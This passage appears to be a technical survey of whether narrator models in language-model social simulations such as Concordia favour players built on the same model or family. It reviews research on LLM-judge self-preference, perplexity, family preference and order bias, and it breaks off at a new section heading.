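# Shared base models between the narrator and the players in language-model simulations

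## Narrator and players in a language-model simulation

A generative social simulation is a computer model of people interacting, in which a language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations, produces what each character says and does. It descends from agent-based modelling, in which social scientists program many simple agents with fixed rules and observe how they behave as a group. In a generative simulation, a language model replaces the rules, and the agents talk in ordinary sentences. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) group the uses under social science, interactive storytelling and the evaluation of AI systems.

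A player agent, or player, is a language model acting as one character, together with its prompts and memory. When players can attempt anything a sentence can describe, the simulated world must be able to respond to anything. In many simulations, a language model called the narrator produces these responses. It reads what a character intends to do, decides what happens as a result, and describes the result to the characters who would notice it. Each of the narrator's decisions is called a ruling.

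The narrator and the players often run on the same model or on two closely related ones. This raises the questions of whether the shared lineage favours some players or lets unsound plans succeed and, if so, whether using a narrator from another model family corrects the problem. Researchers have mostly measured the relevant effects in related settings, where language models judge written answers or simulate users or environments. Findings about judges may not hold for narrators.

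### How Concordia runs a scene

Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, clearly separates the narrator from the players. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues based its structure on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, where a game master plays the world and the other participants play characters in it (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). Concordia's narrator is also called the Game Master.

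A player submits an intention, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The narrator turns it into an event statement, a sentence that establishes what happened. It then updates its record of the world and sends an observation to each player who would have noticed the event. Intentions, event statements and observations are all plain English text. When two players attempt things that conflict, the narrator decides which attempt succeeds.

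The narrator and the players have much the same internal structure. Each has a long-term memory that stores text strings, and a set of components, which are small modules that each keep one short statement up to date, such as "Alice is at work". A player's components describe the character and its circumstances, while the narrator's describe the state of the world. Some components are ordinary program code, which can track money, votes or possessions as numbers. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these quantities grounded variables. Tracking them lets the narrator stop a player from spending more money than it has.

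### One turn at a fruit stall

The Concordia Contest, a 2024 competition between agents, included a haggling setting in which two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over several rounds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, reproduces part of a log from this setting. Maeve Parsnipvale is trying to sell Linnea some bruised apples. Linnea has apparently offered one coin each, and Maeve wants more. The table below shows the steps of Maeve's next turn in the order used by the 2023 version of Concordia. The price comes from the log, but the narrator's ruling is invented for illustration.

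| Step | What happens at the stall | Does a language model run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The narrator's components refresh their notes on the scene: who is at the stall, who owns what. | Yes for notes in prose, no for counts that code keeps |
| 2 | The narrator sends Maeve the part of the scene she can perceive, including Linnea's offer. | Sometimes |
| 3 | Maeve's agent stores the observation and refreshes its own components, such as her situation and her plan. | Yes |
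| 4 | Maeve's agent states an intention: to ask one and a quarter coins an apple and argue that the fruit is still good. | Yes |
| 5 | The narrator rules on the attempt and writes the event statement. Linnea turns an apple over and finds the bruise shallow, or finds it brown to the core. | Yes, through a chain of prompts |
| 6 | The narrator's components take in the event. If apples changed hands, purses and stocks change. | Usually |
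| 7 | Linnea receives an observation of what she saw and heard. | Sometimes |
| 8 | In the Contest, a reward model turns the outcome of the scene into a score. | Yes |

Step 5 gives the narrator most of its discretion. The narrator is not supposed to speak for Linnea, since the game master supplies only the parts of the story that the players' voluntary actions leave open. But the state of the apple is one of those parts, and whatever the narrator writes about it enters Linnea's memory as a fact, which she then relies on when she bargains.

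The 2023 paper also sets the loop out as mathematics. Four of the steps are random draws from a probability distribution $p$, which stands for the language model:

- the player's attempted action, $a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$
- the update of component $i$, $z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$
- the event statement, $e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$
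- the observation for player $i$, $\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the current state of all the components of whichever agent is running, $\mathbf{m}_t$ is its memory, and each $f$ is a function that arranges these into a prompt. The same $p$ appears in all four lines. The player's action $a_t$ is sampled from $p$, and the event statement is then sampled from $p$ given that action, so the narrator decides the outcome of an action drawn from its own distribution. The single symbol may just be shorthand, and the loop would also work with one distribution for the narrator and another for each player.

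The number of these steps that need a language model has changed between versions of the software. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), the library's version notes, show that in August 2025 the developers replaced some of the model calls behind observations with simple text editing. In March 2026 they added a switch that turns off model-written observations, to keep information from leaking to players who should not have it.

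Grounded variables limit the narrator less than one might expect. Code stores the number of coins in Maeve's purse, but something has to work out from an English sentence whether any coins moved. The 2024 version notes, as copied in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), mention an "inventory calculation prompt" and a chain of reasoning for inventories, so in that component a language model read the event and determined the change. The same notes list an option that stops the component from increasing a player's holdings and a rewording of the narrator's prompt so that it equivocates less, so the developers were evidently correcting rulings by adjusting prompts.

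The Contest's organisers also had a language model read the finished logs and summarise each agent's behaviour to describe its negotiating style. In one log, Maeve says she paid two coins apiece for the apples, offers them at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. By her own figures she is selling at a loss, perhaps because the fruit is about to spoil, or she may be bluffing about the two coins. The summary mentions neither possibility and credits her with adaptability, patience and "cooperative intent". One log proves nothing about shared base models, but this one shows how easily a model can describe a plan fluently without checking whether it makes sense.

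### Base models, families and preferences

A base model is a language model that has finished its first and largest round of training, on a huge collection of text, but has not yet been trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers can build many models from one base model. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model, an architecture or much of their training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models are one family, and Google's Gemma 2 models are another. Players in a simulation can be more or less closely related. Two players may run on the same model with different prompts, or on a large and a small model from one family, which have different internal parameters but learned from much the same text.

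Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. Family preference is the same tendency toward output from other models in its family. If the narrator rules for the more persuasive merchant, and that merchant happens to run on a model from the narrator's family, the ruling may still be fair. It shows a preference only if the narrator gives the merchant more support than the quality of its text justifies, so experiments on the subject put a lot of effort into holding quality fixed.

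A narrator can also make the same mistakes as a player. Suppose the model behind Maeve writes that she will rinse the apples in vinegar to make the bruises vanish, which vinegar does not do. A narrator that makes the same mistake writes that the bruises fade, and the plan works. This is not favouritism, because the narrator would let the trick succeed for any player, whatever model that player ran on. Two models have correlated errors when they make the same mistake more often than independent models would, and models that learned from the same text are obvious candidates.

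Family preference would give some players an advantage over others, so it is visible only when the players run on models from different families. Shared mistakes can distort a simulation even when every player runs on the same model and none gains an advantage, because a false belief, such as that vinegar cures bruises, becomes true for all of them in the simulated world.

### One model for every role: the Concordia Contest

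Cost and fairness are both reasons for designers to use a single model, and the Contest is a well-documented example of each. It ran at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. According to Smith and colleagues, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams had a final agent in the evaluation. The agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in settings they had not seen before, all variations on five themes: haggling, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance, and a reality show.

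The organisers supplied the same language model to every entrant, and each entrant wrote a scaffold, the code and prompts that turn the model into a particular agent. In the paper's notation, an agent's behaviour is $\pi \equiv \mathrm{LLM}(f(o))$, where $o$ is what the agent observes, $f$ is the entrant's scaffold and LLM is the shared model. The organisers chose the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that had been further trained to follow instructions. It gave the best performance for its cost among the models they tried, which included Llama and Mistral.

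The organisers argue for using only one model on grounds of fairness and access. Teams with large budgets could not buy an advantage, and differences between agents would reflect their scaffolds rather than the strength of the models behind them. More people could also afford to enter, which mattered because fourteen of the twenty teams that answered a survey afterwards felt constrained by limited computing resources. The organisers acknowledge as a limitation that compute constraints kept them to one model, so they have results only for that model.

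Gemma was the competition's official model and ran the submitted agents, but Smith and colleagues never say which model ran the Game Master, the narrator that resolved the agents' intentions into events. The scoring is also unclear. According to a figure caption, the Game Master computed the scores, but according to the appendix, each environment had a "language model-based reward model" that scored agents on the outcomes the Game Master had generated. Neither passage names the model used.

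The best evidence that Gemma filled every role is in the paper's reproducibility checklist, where the organisers state that the experiments need no particular computing resources beyond access to that one model. If a second model had narrated or scored, anyone repeating the Contest would have needed it too. The version notes from the Contest period are consistent with this but do not settle it. The notes on ecosyste.ms list scripts for evaluating entries and a connection to an outside service that could run Gemma 2 9B, without specifying which model filled which role. However, some entrants complained in the survey of mid-contest changes to "the evaluation model", and the paper does not explain what changed. It is therefore reasonable to infer that Gemma filled every role, but the evidence does not confirm it.

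If the inference is right, the Contest could not have revealed even a large effect of shared lineage. The organisers held the model constant to remove a confounding variable, but this also gave every team's agent the same relation to the narrator. Any bias toward the narrator's own model family would therefore have applied equally to every team. That bias could still have rewarded a scaffold that let Gemma write in its usual style over one that pushed it into an unusual style, and that advantage would have looked like skill in the rankings.

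The margins were small enough for this to matter. In the organisers' reproduction of the evaluation phase, the top five agents' Elo ratings ranged from 1562 to 1588. On the usual scale for Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 26-point gap means that the stronger side wins about 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues note that many agents improved only slightly on the baseline.

### What the current software allows

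Concordia has since made it easier to separate the roles. Version 2.0, from July 2025, turned game masters into "entities", the same kind of software object as the players. In version 2.3.0, of 4 February 2026, Google DeepMind added support for "overriding the default language model either for agents or game masters" in the library's generic simulation, a ready-made template. The wording implies that the template uses one model for everybody by default. Researchers who built a simulation by hand could presumably have used two models earlier, but the template now lets them do so by changing a setting.

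That setting is enough to compare a same-family narrator, which belongs to the same model family as the player it rules on, with a cross-family narrator, which does not. A full test needs more. The note refers to agents as a group and does not mention giving Maeve and Linnea different models, and without a mixed cast there is no way to see whether a narrator favours players from its own family. The note also does not mention the model that scores the outcome. If a user changes the narrator but keeps a reward model from the players' family, the shared lineage moves from step 5 of the turn to step 8.

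## Why a model may favour text like its own

A language model may rule in favour of a player running on the same model for any of three reasons. It may recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. It may favour whatever text it finds predictable, which its own text usually is. Or its own text may be better by the standard it applies, in which case the ruling needs no correction.

Suppose Maeve, the apple seller, runs on the narrator's model, Linnea runs on another company's model, and the narrator keeps ruling for Maeve. Any of these reasons would produce that pattern. But which reason is correct affects who else would gain, and what would happen if every player ran on the narrator's model, as probably happened in the Concordia Contest.

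| Explanation | Who gains from the narrator's rulings | If every player runs on the narrator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Players on the narrator's model, and any others whose writing it mistakes for its own | Nobody gains much, because the narrator would recognise them all alike |
| Predictability | Any player whose intentions the narrator's model finds likely, whatever model wrote them | Players with conventional plans and wording gain over eccentric ones |
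| Real quality | Players with better plans | Players with better plans still gain, and deserve to |

Researchers have tested these explanations on language models used as judges, which compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. None of the judges narrated a simulation, and none is a current frontier model. Most date from 2023 and 2024.

### Recognising its own writing

Researchers had already noticed that models used as judges tend to favour their own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether the models do so because they recognise it. By recognition they mean only that a model can pick out its own text from other texts, and they don't claim that it has a concept of itself.

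The researchers used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs each with a few lines of highlights. Humans had written these summaries, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each wrote their own. The researchers then showed a model its own summary beside one by a human or another model, without saying who wrote either. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which it preferred. The score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means chance. They averaged each score over both orders of presentation because the order strongly affected the answers. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

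GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models were close to chance, with recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, with scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail.

To test whether recognition and preference were connected, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, giving each model further training on examples from 500 articles so that it learned to pick out its own summaries. On XSUM articles held back for testing, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although the training did not target preference. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. The paper's text reports over 90% accuracy for both models after training on 500 examples, but its table shows lower scores for Llama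 2, between 0.45 and 0.79.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions, such as which of two summaries is longer or has more vowels. The scores of these versions fell on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that the link between recognition and preference is not a side effect of the training. However, after GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, it scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on that collection. Training on length had pushed both answers towards the other author's summary. The model may have been answering every question by length, in which case the two scores would move together even if recognition did not cause preference. The researchers accept that their experiments cannot prove causation, but add that a cue such as wordiness might be how a model recognises its own text.

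In a simpler test, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.73 when the labels were correct and 0.32 when they were swapped, so its preference mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail the swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and it made no real difference to Llama 2 on either dataset. Naming the author can therefore sometimes sway a judge. But a narrator's prompt names Maeve and not the model behind her, so the narrator would have to recognise the model from Maeve's text alone.

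### Liking what is predictable

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that follows a context $c$, such as a prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading everything before it. (Models actually work with word fragments, called tokens, but the idea is the same.) Suppose a model gives each word of "Maeve lowers her price" a probability of one half, which makes the perplexity 2. If it gives the last word of "Maeve lowers her piano" a probability of one in a thousand instead, that sentence has a perplexity of about 9.5. Low perplexity means high familiarity.

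Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity is what lies behind self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which a person put a question to two models and voted for the better reply. Eight of the models in the collection served as judges of the same pairs. The bias measure compares two rates of agreement with the human voters:

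$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks its own reply} \mid \text{human did}) - P(\text{judge picks the other reply} \mid \text{human did})$$

GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they had chosen its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had chosen the other one. The difference between these rates gives a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. An unbiased judge would agree equally often in both cases and score zero. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had a clear bias, while most of the others scored near zero.

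GPT-4's figure probably reflects the quality of its replies as well as bias. Voters had chosen its reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons used to calculate those rates. Some of the 278 votes against it must have been close calls or careless clicks, and a judge that considered only quality would have disagreed with many of those too.

The researchers could obtain probabilities from six of the judges. For each pair of replies, they computed the difference in perplexity, grouped the pairs by the size of that difference, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each reply. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that contained the judge's own reply from pairs that did not. For four of the six judges, replies with the same perplexity advantage won about equally often in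 both groups, so authorship seemed to add nothing beyond perplexity. Every judge also gave its own replies a lower perplexity on average than other models' replies, so a general preference for predictable text would look just like self-preference.

This evidence has two gaps. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, although they found the same preference for predictable text in several Llama models. They also studied existing replies without altering any, so predictable replies may have had some other feature, such as a tidy layout, that judges value more than people do. One of their examples suggests such a feature. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began its reply by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4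 preferred the reply with the disclaimer. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 rewards replies that follow its own policies on how to answer.

### Preferring itself for good reason

Quality in summaries and chat replies is partly a matter of taste, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and a set of programming exercises. Eleven models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families acted as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

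To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They measured how often a judge was right when it chose its own answer, and how often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

Most self-preference was justified. Models that did better on a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across the three tasks. When the strongest Llama and Qwen models chose their own maths answers over an opponent's, they were right more than 95% of the time. If players that share a narrator's strong model have better plans, the narrator's rulings in their favour may also be justified.

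When the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) got a maths problem wrong and its opponent got it right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. On knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time. Its overall rates of choosing its own answers were much lower, at 55% for maths and 52% for knowledge. Weaker models made more mistakes but were often less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The smallest Llama judge, for example, chose its own wrong maths answer only 33% of the time.

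This harmful preference fell when the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, from 57% to 19% for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths. Chen and colleagues counted only a model's preference for its own exact output, and left open whether the preference extends to other models in the family.

### A control for hard questions

An 86% rate of choosing one's own wrong answer looks like favouritism, but it need not be. A judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping out the judge's answer. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than an opponent's and measured the judge's probability of voting for it. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost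 to that opponent, and put the same question to the same judge. The quantity of interest is

$$\text{Surplus} = P(\text{judge votes for its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for the stand-in})$$

where the stand-in is the other model's losing answer, and both compete against the same better answer by the opponent. If the difference is zero, the judge treats its own bad answers like anybody else's.

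The researchers applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, covering 37,448 comparisons in all. The table shows a few of the results. The figures for the stand-ins are the support for the judge's own answer minus the reported difference.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Support for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
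|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, knowledge questions | 67.6% | 50.5% | +17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, knowledge questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The paper's abstract reads as if 89.6% were the part that remained, but the introduction and conclusion make clear that it is the part the control explained. On maths, only two of eleven judges still showed significant self-preference, and the figure for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is based on only 20 wrong answers.

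The remaining preference is strongest in the larger Qwen models. It also appears fairly often on knowledge questions and instruction-following. On translation and truthfulness, it appears in every judge tested but is only 3 to 12 points. The benefit of written reasoning also became less certain. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's surplus for its own maths answers was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without it.

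The result on summaries, where the idea began, is the hardest for the recognition account to explain. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had written the worse summary, they gave it about 20 points less support than they gave a stand-in. This may overstate the reversal, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse and the stand-ins for GPT-4 came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3. A stand-in that narrowly lost to the opponent counts as equal to a GPT-4 summary that lost badly. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that answers to subjective tasks are hard to match in this way.

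These findings weaken the predictability account less. If judges support any text that reads as familiar, they will also support other models' fluent wrong answers, and most of the raw preference will disappear when the control is subtracted. Uncertainty alone would produce the same pattern, and the researchers favour that explanation. They found that judges were about as unsure when a pair contained their own answer as when it contained a stand-in. The remaining preference could come from recognition or from the judge's own answer being slightly more predictable, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

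The stand-ins sometimes came from the judge's own family. If the judge strongly favoured its family, it would have supported these stand-ins more, which would have hidden some of its preference for itself. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them, and the results barely changed. This is evidence against a large family preference on these tasks, though they ran the repeat to check their method, not to measure family preference.

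### When the judge becomes a narrator

A judge compares two texts, while a narrator often reads a single intention and says what happens as a result. Panickssery and colleagues also showed models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Recognition fell for all three models. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart with any success, and it rarely claimed a summary as its own, even when it had written it. An intention can be as short as "Alex makes breakfast", which gives a narrator even less evidence of style than a summary would. Of the three explanations, recognition looks the least likely to apply to narrators.

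Predictability carries over more easily, because the judges showed their preferences without knowing who had written what. Hiding the player's name would not stop a narrator from preferring predictable text. A basic result in information theory, Gibbs' inequality, explains why a shared model could matter here. If a player's action $a$ comes from model $p$, then for any other model $q$

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[-\log p(a)] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[-\log q(a)]$$

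On average, no model predicts a player's text better than the model that wrote it. This is guaranteed only when both models are given the same prompt, and a narrator's prompt differs from a player's. A narrator may also predict another model's text better than its own model's. For example, if Linnea's model writes flat, conventional sentences, the narrator may predict them better than anything Maeve's model produces.

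Quality is harder to separate from bias in a simulation than in a maths test. Chen and colleagues could call a preference harmful because they had an answer key. Nothing outside the narrator's text determines whether the bruise on Linnea's apple is shallow, so a ruling for Maeve can't be wrong as a maths answer can. A researcher could sort rulings as Chen and colleagues sorted verdicts only for plans that can be checked outside the simulation, such as one that relies on the claim that vinegar removes bruises.

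The control used by Roytburg and colleagues would also remove an effect that matters to a simulation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as likely to favour another model's wrong answer to a knowledge question as a correct one. A study of self-preference can subtract this as background, but a narrator with the same weakness would let many unsound plans succeed. The plans would only have to read as sensible, so the narrator would not need to recognise the player.

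## Family preference once quality is held fixed

In the experiments described so far, judges mostly compared their own answers with other models' answers. A narrator may instead rule on another model from its own family, as when a designer runs a large Qwen model as the narrator and a small, cheap one as each player. Several groups have measured whether judges favour text by other models in their family. Their judges compared or scored texts, and none is a current frontier model, but these results are still the closest measurements to this case.

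### Four families judge each other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design, in which every judge family assesses every candidate family. It compared four families of freely downloadable models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family has a larger model, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and a smaller one, with 7 to 9 billion. The researchers also tried a fifth family, Falcon, but excluded it from the main analysis under criteria they had set before computing any preference scores, partly because the Falcon judge called 88.5% of its comparisons ties.

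The prompts were open-ended requests from three public collections. For each of 194 prompts, the researchers had one response from each of the four families, which made six pairs. A judge from each family read every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, giving 9,312 judgments. A winning response scored 1, a losing one 0, and each response in a tie 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores from the two orders, so if a judge picked a different winner in each order, both responses got 0.5.

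Judge family $j$'s support for candidate family $c$, written $P(j,c)$, is the average score $j$ gives $c$. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, because every point it gives one response is withheld from another.

### Why a strong family's judge looks biased

Awuni and colleagues split each of these numbers into four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, which is 0.5. $a_j$ is judge $j$'s tendency to score all candidates highly, and it is zero in this design because raising one response's score lowers another's. $b_c$ is the general strength of candidate family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support judge $j$ gives that family beyond what its general strength predicts. The $\gamma_{jc}$ terms sum to zero across each judge's row and down each candidate's column. Family preference is $\gamma_{ff}$, the extra support that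 family $f$'s judge gives family $f$.

The obvious test takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the other three. Since the four numbers add up to 2, the other three average $(2 - P(f,f))/3$, and the difference is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{2 - P(f,f)}{3} = \frac{4}{3}\left(P(f,f) - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The test's result still includes the family's general strength, $b_f$. A fair judge from a strong family will seem to favour its relatives because they write better responses, while the test can miss a real preference in a judge from a weak family. The test's results had a correlation of 0.95 with a separate estimate of each family's ability, inferred from which responses beat which, so the test was mostly measuring ability.

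The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and change the judge, for example by asking whether Qwen's responses get more support from the Qwen judge than from the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges. The candidate's strength appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \gamma_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f}\gamma_{jf} = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

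The last step works because the extras in a column add up to zero, so the other three judges' extras add up to $-\gamma_{ff}$. Awuni and colleagues call the result a lift. The table shows both tests. The researchers report the obvious test's scores for Qwen and Yi, and the scores for Llama and Gemma follow from the first formula.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift (same candidate, different judges) | Obvious test (same judge, different candidates) |
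|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The Qwen and Yi judges both support responses from their own model family 7.6 percentage points more often than the other judges do. The raw support rates make Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, because Yi's responses are weak enough that even the Yi judge supports them only about half the time. The family preference is statistically significant for all four families, although Llama's is only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.0.

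### How large the preference is

The average lift across the four families is 6.7 points, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues looked at the ten best models on a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the typical gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale because the two quantities are different.

The lift overstates a judge's bias toward its own family, because the judges used for comparison have relatives of their own, and in a third of their comparisons the opponent is one of those relatives. If each judge adds an amount $\delta$ to its own family's support and is otherwise neutral, the lift is $\tfrac{4}{3}\delta$, so a lift of 6.7 points corresponds to a bias of about 5 points. Replacing a judge from one candidate's family with a judge from the other's would then move the result by about 10 points, because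 the bias changes direction.

A narrator makes a similar choice when two players attempt conflicting actions. If Maeve and Linnea both reach for the last basket of pears, and the narrator favours its own model family as much as these judges do, an even contest becomes roughly 55 to 45 in favour of the player from that family. The analogy is weaker when only one player acts, because there is no rival text to compare.

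### What the quality checks can show

All four judges read the same responses, so differences in quality between responses cannot produce the lift. The judges may still apply different standards. For example, the Gemma judge may give higher scores to responses that show the habits Google trained into all its Gemma models.

Awuni and colleagues nevertheless tested quality further with human labels. Three language-technology researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which model had written which response. The team discarded one annotator's labels under preset criteria. The other two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which all four judges had also assessed. The team then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support from whether judge and candidate share a family. The coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 log-odds without the human verdict in the regression and 0.382 with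 it.

This is weak confirmation because the check could hardly have come out differently. Every labelled pair went to all four judges, and exactly one of them shared a family with any given candidate. The human verdict on a pair is the same for every judge, so it is unrelated to which judge shares a candidate's family, and controlling for it cannot remove the family effect. The same applies to the controls for response length and for each family's estimated ability. A more informative test would be whether judges depart from the human verdict more often when this benefits a candidate from their own family. That would help show whether the extra support is a mistake or a defensible difference in taste.

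The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers ran the analysis 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The global lift was always positive, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 7.7 points on two of the prompt collections and 3.9 on the third, WildBench, which consists of real users' requests. Removing the Qwen judge cut the global lift to 3.7.

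The main run used compressed models. The researchers repeated the judging with uncompressed ones and got a lift of 6.6, almost the same as the original result. But the repeat used the smaller judges, whose compressed versions had produced a lift of only 4.6, so the close match may be a coincidence.

The claim that no judge scored its own output may not hold for the repeat runs, which used smaller judges. If it holds for the main run, in which the larger models judged, the smaller models presumably wrote the responses, so the repeat runs would have measured self-preference. This uncertainty does not affect the main result, but it makes the repeat runs weaker evidence about family preference.

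### How much of it is familiarity

The previous section described evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues tested whether this extends to relatives' text. For each judgment, they recorded the probability that the judge's model assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for relatives' responses and −1.38 for other families' responses. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so the judges' models assigned about twice the probability to each token of a relative's text, on average.

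Adding this difference in predictability to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. A response that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win roughly 57% of them with the first coefficient and 53% with the second. Predictability, unlike length or the human verdict, depends on who is judging, so controlling for it could change the result. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

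This result does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. A shared way of laying out an answer, for example, might make a response both more predictable and more attractive to a related judge. A judge may also find good writing predictable, in which case the measure partly captures quality that the judge is right to value. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable has no causal effect. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat the 61% as a description of their data, and say a direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

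Similarity between the judge's style and the candidate's, as measured by a general-purpose model that compares texts, did not predict support. The measure captures broad similarity of meaning and style but can miss surface features such as lists and hedging, so this result does not rule those features out as the cause of the family preference.

### The order of the responses

The judges' preference for whichever response came first was much stronger than their preference for models in their own family. They chose the first response in 77.8% of judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The Gemma judge changed its verdict most often, on 78.8% of pairs, followed by Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%.

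Indecision alone cannot explain self-contradiction rates above one half. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability $p$ each time it sees the pair, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability $q$ contradicts itself with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ when the order is swapped. Gemma's rate of 78.8% fits a judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time.

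Judging each pair in both orders cancels this habit but also hides some family preference, because when a judge reverses its verdict, each response gets 0.5 and any lean toward the judge's own family is lost. Among pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times, the global lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as the true size of the preference, because it covers only those consistent pairs, and the Qwen judge supplied many more of them than the Gemma judge.

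A narrator that resolves a conflict usually reads the players' intentions once, in whatever order the software lists them. If the narrator behaves like these judges, Maeve may gain more from coming first in the prompt than from running on a model related to the narrator's.

### Scoring one response at a time

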